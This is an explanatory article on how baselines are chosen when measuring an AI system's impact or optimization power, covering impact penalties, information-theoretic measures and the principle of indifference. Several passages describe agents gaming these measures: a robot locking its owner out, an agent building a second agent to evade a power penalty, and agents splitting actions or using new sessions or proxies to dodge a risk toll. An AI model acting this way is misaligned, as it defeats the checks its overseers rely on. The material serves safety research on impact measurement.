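# Choosing the baseline distribution when measuring an AI system's impact or optimization

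## What a baseline is and why the measures need one

Measuring the impact of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means estimating how much the system changed the world, and measuring its optimization means estimating how strongly it steered the world toward some goal. Both estimates need a baseline, which is a state, a probability distribution or a way of behaving that the measurer compares with what actually happened. Much of the work on baselines comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that a capable system could pursue a harmless goal by destructive means. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that an AI told to filter spam could comply by shutting down the internet. They would rather have it filter the spam and leave everything else roughly as it would have been, but it is difficult to specify how everything else would have been.

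Suppose a room holds ten objects, and four are out of place at noon. A household robot puts those four away during the afternoon, so all ten are in place at seven in the evening. Compared with the room at noon, four objects differ. But the owner always tidies up after coming home at six, so the room would have looked the same at seven if the robot had stayed off. Compared with that room, no objects differ. Compared with a room where a fair coin toss decides whether each object is in its place, five differ on average. The robot's effect is therefore four, zero or five, depending on the comparison. An owner deciding whether the robot is worth its price needs the second comparison, while the third is more useful to a stranger who wants to know whether anyone has tidied the room at all.

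### Terms

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the measurer chooses. If the room has ten objects with two possible positions each, it has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states. An outcome is whatever the measurer scores at the end, which may be a summary of the state. For example, if only the number of objects in place matters, there are 11 outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "when something is out of place, put it away with probability 0.9, otherwise stand still".

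A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the possibilities. The coin tosses give each state a probability of 1/1,024 and the outcome "exactly five in place" a probability of 252/1,024, or about 0.25. A default distribution assigns probabilities on the assumption that the system under study is absent or not optimizing.

Bits turn probabilities into a scale that adds up. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a one-in-eight event carries 3 bits, and a fully tidy room carries 10 bits if coins decided the arrangement. (Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses this logarithm to score how well an outcome serves a goal.) Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution:

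$$H(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}$$

The room arranged by coin tosses has an entropy of 10 bits. If a fairly neat lodger instead leaves each object in place with probability 0.9, the entropy is about 4.7 bits.

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, expresses how far a distribution $P$ departs from another distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

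A robot that always leaves the room tidy departs from the coin-tossed room by 10 bits and from the lodger's room by 1.5 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. For a single object, a 0.9 chance of being in place measured against a 0.5 chance gives 0.53 bits, while 0.5 measured against 0.9 gives 0.74 bits. The quantity is infinite when $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $P$, so a default distribution that rules out too much gives no usable number. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

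### Baseline, deviation measure and scale

Most proposals for limiting impact subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, the number that the designer has the agent maximize. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most of them:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward for the task, $b_t$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure (the rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number), and $\lambda$ is a scale factor that sets the penalty per unit of deviation. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, scoring an action by its outcome minus a factor times its rate of harm, with harm defined relative to a reference action.

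Suppose the robot earns 10 for putting the objects away itself, the deviation is the number of objects that differ at seven o'clock, and the scale is 3. The robot can tidy, stand still while the owner tidies, or lock the owner out so that the room stays as it was.

| What the robot does | No penalty | Baseline: room at noon | Baseline: robot off | Baseline: coin-tossed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
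| Tidies | 10 | −2 | 10 | −5 |
| Stands still | 0 | −12 | 0 | −15 |
| Locks the owner out | 0 | 0 | −12 | −15 |

Locking the owner out scores best with the noon baseline and worst with the robot-off baseline, where the robot tidies instead. Using the coin-tossed room as the baseline doesn't affect the choice. Every possible arrangement differs from that room by five objects on average, so the penalty lowers the score in each row by 15 and the ranking stays the same.

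Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, argued for choosing the baseline and the deviation measure separately, because each produces its own kind of bad behaviour. One deviation measure they examined depends on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible and brings the penalty to its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no further penalty. Changing the baseline does not fix this. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline and averages this over all states, so the penalty grows with the damage.

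Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for every kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would release. The controller will prefer a reaction with little waste, even if most of that waste is poisonous, to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. The idle plant is a sensible baseline, but kilograms are a poor measure of harm. Scaling the penalty up or down only moves the plant between standing idle and risking a poisonous release.

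The scale can also cause problems. In the noon column above, the robot locks the owner out at any scale over 2.5 and tidies at any lower scale. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering it in fixed steps can jump straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

The same choice of comparison arises when someone only wants to judge a system's performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid in which people like being near one square and dislike being near another. If no agent is deployed, the expected value of the future is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. A future unrelated to what people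 want, such as a uniformly random one, has an expected value of 0. An agent whose deployment leads to a value of 5 is therefore 5 better than the random future and 0.9 better than people staying where they are forever, but 2.8 worse than not deploying it.

Marklund and colleagues use two of these baselines together. They call a performance $V$ "η-catastrophic" when

$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}),$$

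where $V^{\emptyset}$ is the value with no agent and $V^{\perp}$ the value of the unrelated future. The agent that scores 5 has lost 2.8 of the 7.8 between them, so it meets the definition for any η up to about 0.36. The gap between the two baselines does the work of the scale factor, which spares the designer one arbitrary number at the cost of a second baseline to defend.

### Where baselines come from

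Some baselines assume ignorance about what would happen. The measurer lists the possibilities and weights them by a rule. The rule might weight them equally, as evenly as the known facts allow, or more heavily the shorter their descriptions are. The coin-tossed room is an example. The advantage of these baselines is that they don't require a forecast, but the result then depends entirely on the list and the rule.

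Other baselines are counterfactual, meaning they describe what would have happened without the system. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the AI's activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Their baseline is the probability distribution over worlds in which the gas blocks the signal. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a "noop" action, equivalent to being off for one time step, and ask what state the world would be in if the agent had taken it. The room at noon is also a counterfactual baseline if we treat it as a very crude forecast that nothing would have changed.

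A measurer can also record what an existing model or a person does and use that behaviour as the baseline. This is often the easiest data to get. How to interpret a higher or lower score then depends on how good the reference was, and Marklund and colleagues point out that a system can do worse than a good reference policy without doing any harm. They make a similar complaint about the most common reference point in reinforcement learning theory, the best achievable performance. It is an upper limit, not what would happen by default, and a system can fall short of it and still be very useful.

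### What to ask of a baseline

A good measure should give the same value when the same facts are described differently, but many do not. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing all possible worlds into cells according to a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One penalty they propose is the largest difference, over all cells, between a cell's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. Suppose the room has just two cells, tidy and untidy. If the robot makes tidiness certain and the neat lodger alone would achieve it with probability 0.35, the penalty is 0.65. If each cell is then split into a hundred equally likely ones by an irrelevant detail, such as the exact angle of a curtain, the penalty falls to 0.0065, though the robot has done nothing different. Relative entropy stays at 1.5 bits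 after this split, because both distributions divide in the same proportions. But it still depends on the description when the default distribution itself comes from counting cells. Someone who counts "tidy" and "untidy" as two equal possibilities will find 1 bit in the tidy room, where the coin-tosser found 10.

The measure should also exclude changes the system did not cause. The noon baseline fails here, since it counts the owner's tidying as impact even when the robot is idle. Excluding the effects of chance is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, after which the voter swings a very close election. The consequences are large, but any small event could have had them, and the AI could not have predicted the direction of the effect. They conclude that impact should cover only changes that one could have predicted beforehand,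 which is a reason to compare probability distributions instead of single histories. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated world for testing side effects, compares distributions because its dynamics are chaotic. Its baseline is the distribution of all states that could follow if the agent did nothing.

The safety of the baseline matters most when the measure shapes behaviour, because a penalty pushes the agent toward the baseline even if the baseline is unsafe. Inaction is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but not, as Lindner and colleagues point out, for an agent driving a car on a highway.

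Baselines also differ in how hard they are to determine. A starting state requires no computation. Inside a simulator, the inaction baseline requires a second run from a copy of the initial state. Outside a simulator there is no copy to run, so *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists a prediction model, along with the default world and the measure of difference, among the things any judgement of impact needs. An error in that model causes an error in the baseline.

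Finally, two parties might manipulate the result, each in a different way. The agent faces a fixed measure and can choose actions that score well on it, such as locking the owner out. Naiff and Goel discuss another example, in which an agent penalized for gaining power builds a second agent whose power the measure does not count. A simpler method is to split one large action into many small ones. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) addresses this in a scheme that would charge an AI agent a risk toll before each action with outside effects. Suppose the toll is the square of the sum at stake. One payment of 10 costs 100, but ten payments of 1, each priced separately, cost 10 in total. Chen would instead charge each action for the amount it adds to the toll on the running total, so the ten payments cost 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19,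 which is again 100. The proof that splitting does not lower the toll holds only within one set of accounts. An agent that can open a new session or act through a proxy may still avoid the full charge, unless the contract links the accounts.

The measurer, by contrast, can choose the baseline after the actions are over. In Chen's scheme, the toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default, such as a simulated trade in place of a real one. If the real trade carries a risk of 100 and the simulated one a risk of 5, the toll is 95. An operator who could name a smaller real trade, with a risk of 60, as the "safe" default could reduce the toll to 40 without changing the action. Chen therefore writes the default into the contract beforehand and forbids the operator to change it after seeing the toll.

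Fixing the baseline in advance does not stop the agent from exploiting it, and publishing the baseline may even make this easier. If several measures are available that no agent can game, the measurer can still choose the one that gives the preferred result. For example, the maker of the tidying robot can correctly advertise that it put four objects in order, and a rival can reply, also correctly, that it made no difference to the evening.

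## Optimization power as improbability under a default distribution

Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses a ranking of outcomes and a weight for each outcome. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of total weight belonging to outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. If there are eight outcomes of equal weight and the second best occurs, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0.

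The weights need not be equal. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, take them from a default distribution $p$:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

The sum runs over every outcome $y$ at least as good as $x$, so the score measures how improbable it is to do at least this well by default. If the two best of the eight outcomes have default probabilities of 1/4 each, reaching the second best scores 1 bit. If they have probabilities of 1/64 each, it scores 5 bits.

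The tidying robot's score also depends on the baseline. Suppose the robot leaves nine of the ten objects in place. Under the coin-toss baseline, the probability of a result at least this good is 11/1,024, so the robot scores 6.5 bits. Under the neat-lodger baseline, the probability is 0.74, so the robot scores 0.44 bits.

Yudkowsky describes optimization power both as the relative size of the target and as how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer. These descriptions agree only if all the possible outcomes are equally likely without an optimizer. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which they can differ greatly. In the example, the best outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the other outcomes are a huge number of ways in which they might break. If every outcome counts equally, anyone who leaves physics alone gets a very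 high optimization score. If the default is based on what would have happened anyway, the score is zero.

The ranking of outcomes matters as much as their weights. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed and is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it into the position that saves the world counts as 1 bit of optimization. The second law of thermodynamics requires the operator to release a bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but people don't care what the photon does. If they cared about every photon as much as the switch, they could never optimize anything.

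A measurer who chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome can find optimization in any outcome. For example, any sequence of thirty fair coin flips scores 30 bits if the measurer assumes that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a description of what the mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the description of later events by more than its own length.

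People also apply defaults without noticing. Yudkowsky remarks that a solution that comes easily to humans seems probable to them, and so doesn't seem to require optimization, though a chimpanzee might never find it. He thought people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress partly because they compared machines with the obvious human solution rather than with random noise.

### How much better an outcome is

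A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (Altair, 2012) objects that an optimizer that misses far better outcomes can score the same as one that had nothing much better to find.

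The obvious remedy is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. But the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Altair considered measuring how fast expected utility grows relative to its current size, but this depends on the zero. Adding 1,000 to every utility turns a rise from 1 to 2, which is a doubling, into a rise from 1,001 to 1,002, which is an increase of about 0.1%. Altair tentatively suggested that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources.

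MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring utility from the worst outcome, $x_w$, instead. Their variant is based on the share of the default's expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one:

$$OP_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y) \ge u(x)} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(x_w)]}{\sum_y p(y)\,[u(y)-u(x_w)]}$$

This measure no longer depends on the zero or unit of the utility scale, but it handles the three-outcome case badly. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best always scores 0. The best outcome scores 0.93 bits if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, but only 0.14 bits if they are 0, 1 and 10, even though it stands out much more in the second case.

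An outcome that cannot happen can also change the score. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the best outcome scores 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises that score to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel noticed this sensitivity, but they describe the score as becoming arbitrarily low. With the formula above, it instead approaches Yudkowsky's score. A commenter suggested measuring from the default's expected utility, but that makes the denominator zero.

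Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits in another way. An efficient code describes an outcome of probability $m$ in $\log_2(1/m)$ bits, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. For a finite set of outcomes, choose

$$m(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of $x$ then takes $\log_2 Z - u(x)$ bits. Each unit of utility shortens it by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average description length.

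The equivalence is exact, but it does not provide a scale. If a good outcome has utility 1 and a bad one 0, raising the chance of the good one from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 0.4 bits on average. Doubling both utilities doubles the saving to 0.8 bits without changing the agent's behavior. The distribution $m$ also describes the world the agent is pushing toward, not a default. Wentworth splits the average description length into the entropy of the actual outcomes and their relative entropy from $m$, so an agent can shorten the description by making the world more predictable or more like the target.

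### Six conditions and what they leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for something like Shannon's theory of information, in which a few reasonable requirements lead to a unique measure. They went on to state six conditions for a score that depends on the default $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that the agent's action brings about, and the utility function $u$:

1. Continuity: the score has no sudden jumps as $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ changes.
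2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
4. The score is zero whenever expected utility is the same as under the default.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a strictly higher score.
6. An agent that picks between two actions at random gets the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's possible outcomes, meets only the second, third and sixth. If three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best and worst outcomes with equal probability scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

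A measure that meets all six conditions exists, but it is just expected utility in another unit. The averaging rule means that each outcome must have a score of its own, $f(x)$, and that an action's score is the average of these. Since a higher expected utility always brings a higher score, averaging $f$ ranks all gambles exactly as averaging $u$ does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so $f(x) = a\,u(x) + b$ with $a$ positive. Finally, the default itself must score zero, which fixes $b$. The result is

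$$OP(p, p_a, u) = a\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[u]\big).$$

Only the unit $a$ remains open. It has to shrink when the utilities are scaled up, so it could be one divided by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed measuring utility in standard deviations under the default, which fits the same formula. The two authors regard the result as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure of this kind, but they can't rule out that some clever choice of $a$, depending on both $p$ and $u$, would give one.

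One could also reject a condition, such as the fifth. A menial job may pay more than a successful armed robbery, even though the robbery is harder to carry out. If the goal is income, the fifth condition gives the job the higher score. That is suitable for measuring how well an agent serves its goal, but not how difficult its achievements are.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the averaging rule. His measure begins with a notion of disturbance that takes no account of goals, here relative entropy from the default. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as high an expected utility:

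$$OP_G = \min_{p'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D(p\,\|\,p')$$

If the agent makes things worse than the default, the score is minus the size of the smallest disturbance that would repair the loss. This score satisfies the other five conditions, and wasted motion does not raise it.

Suppose that the default gives a good outcome a probability of 0.5 and the agent raises it to 0.9. With only two outcomes, no smaller disturbance would do as well, so the score is

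$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

If the agent also makes an irrelevant coin land heads nine times in ten, the total disturbance doubles to 1.47 bits, but the score stays at 0.74. Yudkowsky's measure gives the good outcome 1 bit and the bad one 0, so its average is 0.9 bits.

| Measure | Default left alone (0.5) | Agent (0.9) | Certain success (1) |
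|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's, averaged | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits | 1 bit |
| Garrabrant's | 0 | 0.74 bits | infinite |
| Description length saved (utilities 1 and 0) | 0 | 0.4 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Standard deviations gained | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Yudkowsky's measure gives the untouched world half a bit, because the good outcome sometimes happens by luck. With a continuous range of outcomes, an untouched world averages 1.44 bits. Subtracting the default's score corrects this and leaves the agent in the table with 0.4 bits.

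Garrabrant's score is infinite when success is certain, because the default distribution still allows failure. It rises steeply as the success rate approaches 1, from 0.74 bits at 0.9 to 2.33 at 0.99 and 3.98 at 0.999. In practice, the score would depend on a failure rate that is hard to estimate, since a hundred successes in a row are compatible with a success rate of either 0.99 or 0.999.

The choice of default also affects the two measures differently. If the agent's success rate stays at 0.9 and the default probability of success is 1/1,024, Yudkowsky's average is 9 bits and Garrabrant's score is 3.31. If the default probability falls to about one in a million, Yudkowsky's average doubles to 18 bits, while Garrabrant's score rises only to 3.32. With two outcomes, Garrabrant's score can never exceed the logarithm of one over the failure rate, however unfavourable the default. A seller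 who picks a pessimistic default can therefore exaggerate a product's achievement much more under Yudkowsky's measure than under Garrabrant's. However, Garrabrant's measure also gives nearly the same score to a one-in-a-thousand feat as to a one-in-a-million feat.

Without the averaging rule, single outcomes have no scores. An agent that tosses a coin between leaving the world alone and using the 0.9 plan succeeds with probability 0.7. Garrabrant's measure gives this agent 0.13 bits, whereas averaging the scores of the two plans would give 0.37. To score the robot, the measurer therefore has to know how often it would have succeeded, not just that it tidied the room once.

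### Taking the agent out of the default

The definitions so far take the default as given. Altair found it hard to say what "in the absence of" an optimizer means. It could mean that the optimizer's matter is gone, that the matter is present but inactive, or that the optimizer never existed. Absence is easier to imagine for an AI in a box than for natural selection or a forest fire.

Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, argues that the measurer's own beliefs cannot supply the default distribution. Yudkowsky had described a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he could not predict the turns but could predict that they would arrive. To score the friend, one imagines a driver who turns at random at each intersection. Under Yudkowsky's actual beliefs, however, the arrival scores almost nothing, because he expects to reach the airport on time whichever way the car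 turns. To get the random-driver baseline, he would have to forget that the friend is competent while remembering the streets and the traffic. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need some way of detecting agents, in which case the measure could be used to check a suspected agent but not to find one.

A commenter replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed, but doubted that there is a satisfactory mathematical version. The objection is most serious for someone searching the world for unknown optimizers. It matters less to the owner of a tidying robot, who already knows where the agent is and only has to decide what to put in its place.

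Demski's alternative uses an observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Alice, the observer, regards Bob as optimizing some goal if, on learning his choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and she has not, she would copy his bet. This test gives a yes or no answer instead of a number of bits. Demski gets a rough ranking by asking whether Alice would still follow Carol after hearing from Bob, but a commenter showed that Carol can outrank Bob, and Bob outrank Dan, without Carol outranking Dan. Alice also fails to recognize agents weaker than herself, such as a poor chess player. Demski would judge these agents from the standpoint of more limited beliefs, but then someone has to choose which beliefs to use as the baseline.

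Another commenter, on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, thinks finding the right default is the entire problem. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To build a default that reflects this, someone must already know which tasks are hard, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. The commenter is also uneasy about defining a property of the world in terms of somebody's probabilities.

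Someone who thinks the room has a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot will credit the robot with 11 bits. The reply in the same discussion was to replace this personal belief with an experiment that sets up the same messy room twice and puts the robot in only one of them. This works well for outcomes that are fairly common by default. But for an 11-bit score, one would need about two thousand robot-free rooms to expect even one tidy room, so large scores will usually depend on a model of what happens without the robot.

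Runs are easy to repeat in a simulator. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests pairing a reference agent, such as one that does nothing, with the same environment and calculating how likely each state is at each time step. The measurer must still choose the reference agent, the starting conditions, and the time at which to score. The time matters because the tidying robot makes a difference only until the owner has tidied up. To compare agents over a whole period, the post adds up each agent's expected scores across the time steps, which turns the measurement into an ordinary reward to maximize. The post expresses doubt that a definition based on ranking alone adds much.

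### Evidence and effort

Yudkowsky also presents the score as evidence of an optimizer, since a result that would be very surprising without one suggests that there is one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares this to a common mistake with p-values. The score uses the probability of doing at least this well by default, but the evidence depends on how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and without one. If every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing at least that well by default is only 1/1,024.

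The commenter added that the argument works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Even then, the score overstates the evidence. If an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall in any of the hundred one-bit intervals up to 100, the chance of landing between 10 and 11 bits is 1/100 with an optimizer and, for finely graded outcomes, 1/2,048 without one. The result is therefore about 20 times as likely with an optimizer as without one, not 1,024 times as a score of 10 bits might suggest. Detecting optimization requires a forecast of what an optimizer would do as well as a default distribution.

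Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, points out that the score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One reply was that the small improvement is due to the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, another hundred bits can't add much. This defends the score as a measure of search, but assessing impact still requires knowing the size of the change.

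A commenter in the same thread objected that the measure ignores time and computing resources, so an exhaustive search would get the maximum score. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that an AI that spends a year searching without result and is then destroyed would score zero. They eventually agreed that the score makes sense for a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, but not for an algorithm in the abstract. Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

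Two systems with very different abilities can still get the same score. Another commenter compares subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a task for which no generally fast method is known. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator that solves the subtraction then scores the same as a machine that can solve any such formula. Telling them apart would require testing both on a range of problems.

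### Basins of attraction

Alex Flint's 2020 definition says an optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not separate the agent from the world, so there is no agent to remove. Flint's examples include a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still reaches the right answer. Builders on a construction site are similar, since they will replace a wall that disappears overnight. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap is not one either, because it keeps water in the bottle but does not return a drop placed outside.

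Flint compares systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be. A ball rolling into a valley reaches the bottom from many starting points, and with a robot's help it will also get past a barrier. Demski agrees that this approach avoids the artificial baseline in which the agent is missing.

We can tell whether a system optimizes without choosing a baseline distribution, because a target set that lies inside the basin of states leading to it must be smaller than the basin. Scoring how much the system optimizes requires measuring both sets. A natural score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target's, which is Yudkowsky's measure with every state in the basin weighted equally. A program that sets a 32-bit variable to zero then scores 32 bits, and one that does the same to a 64-bit variable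 scores 64, though neither task is difficult.

Counting physical arrangements still requires someone to decide which variables count, as with Yudkowsky's switch. In a closed system, the number of microscopic arrangements does not shrink as the system evolves, so a building site appears to move into a smaller set only because we ignore what happens to its waste heat. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* would instead compare a system's path with the average of all possible paths, and accepts that this average requires a weight for each path.

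## The principle of indifference: counting possibilities equally

The simplest way to weight a list of possibilities is to weight them equally. Yudkowsky's score is then $\log_2(N/k)$ bits, where $k$ of the $N$ possibilities are at least as good as what happened. The usual justification for equal weights is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when one has no reason to distinguish them.

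Laplace wrote in 1814 that the probability of an event is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided we are equally undecided about each. Keynes named the principle in 1921. In his version, alternatives are equally probable relative to what we know if we know of no reason to assert one rather than another. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, quotes both men, along with Keynes's immediate warning that the rule may lead to contradictions.

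Measurements based on the principle of indifference depend on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry*, recounts an argument by Daniel Bernoulli from the 1730s. The six known planets all orbited within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Bernoulli assumed that all angles of tilt were equally likely, so he gave each orbit a probability of 1/12, multiplied the six together, and concluded that chance could not explain the alignment. The product is about 3 in 10 million, or 21.5 bits. If all directions of an orbit's axis are equally likely instead, a tilt of at most 7.5 degrees has a probability of only about 1/117, because few directions lie that close to the sun's own axis. Under that assumption, the alignment of the six orbits measures 41 bits.

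### The case for equal weights

The principle rests on the idea that beliefs should follow evidence. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack (2010) states that if you have no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, you should not believe either more than the other. Novack counts everything relevant to rational belief as a reason, so anyone who favored A in this situation would do so for no reason.

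This version doesn't mention numbers, and someone who suspends judgement on both A and B complies with it. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, similarly finds two parts in Keynes's statement. The first, which is close to a truism, is that we should treat two cases alike if we have no reason to distinguish them. The second is the assumption that treating them alike means giving them equal probabilities.

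Gallow's *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes a weak principle of indifference from a strong one. The weak principle requires equal confidence in possibilities when the evidence about them is symmetric. The strong principle adds that, without evidence, every possibility you recognise is symmetric with every other. A uniform baseline needs the strong principle, since the measurer starts with a list of possibilities and no evidence about them.

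The strong principle has had some impressive successes. In the eighteenth century, Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines would cross one of them. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every distance and angle is equally likely, the answer is $1/\pi$, about 0.32. Van Fraassen reports that experiments have agreed with this very well. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles, also begins by treating all microscopic arrangements of an isolated system as equally probable.

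### One target, three scores

Van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm. We know nothing else about the factory. How probable is a cube with an edge of at most 1 cm?

| Quantity treated as uniform | Full range | Target | Probability | Score for hitting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Area of a face | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 | 2 bits |
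| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The rows describe the same cubes, so a controller that keeps the edge within 1 cm achieves 1, 2 or 3 bits of optimization, depending on which quantity the measurer treats as uniform. Treating the tenth power of the edge as uniform gives 10 bits. If smaller is better, this choice never changes which of two cubes scores higher, but it does affect comparisons with other tasks. Tidying two objects in the coin-tossed room scores 2 bits, which is more than, equal to or less than the cube's score depending on the row.

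Novack shows that the contradiction does not depend on exact probabilities. The example is a factory that makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches, and the argument runs as follows:

1. We have no more reason to expect a side below 1 inch than one above it. We also have no more reason to expect an area between 0 and 1 square inches than one between 1 and 2.
2. By the principle, we should therefore believe the two possibilities in each pair equally.
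3. A side below 1 inch and an area below 1 square inch are the same thing, so we should believe them equally too.
4. If we believe A and B equally, and B and C equally, we should believe A and C equally. So an area between 1 and 2 is as credible as a side above 1 inch.
5. But a side above 1 inch allows any area between 1 and 4. Since areas above 2 are possible, it must be more credible than an area between 1 and 2.

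The last two steps contradict each other, so a defender of the principle has to give up something else. Roger White gives up step 1. As Novack explains, White argues that the strength of evidence obeys its own versions of steps 4 and 5. If so, the two pairs in step 1 can't both be evenly balanced, and people who reject the principle of indifference face the same puzzle. Novack objects that someone who knows nothing about the factory would then have more evidence for one possibility than for another.

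Novack gives up step 4. Suppose the police show a witness a long row of colour samples, two neighbours at a time, and ask which is the colour of the getaway car. The witness can't tell neighbours apart, so has no more reason to choose one than the other. But the first and thousandth samples are obviously different, and the witness may have good reason to prefer the first. Novack also rejects a weaker assumption that would bring the contradiction back, and accepts that rational beliefs need not behave like probabilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. Instead, every outcome that might or might not happen gets the same value, and so does each of the narrower outcomes that make it up.

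These replies may save the principle as a rule about belief, but they don't provide a baseline. White's argument implies that at least one of the two pairs is unbalanced, but we can't determine from it which one. Novack and Norton keep both pairs balanced by giving up probabilities, but the score is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be calculated without one.

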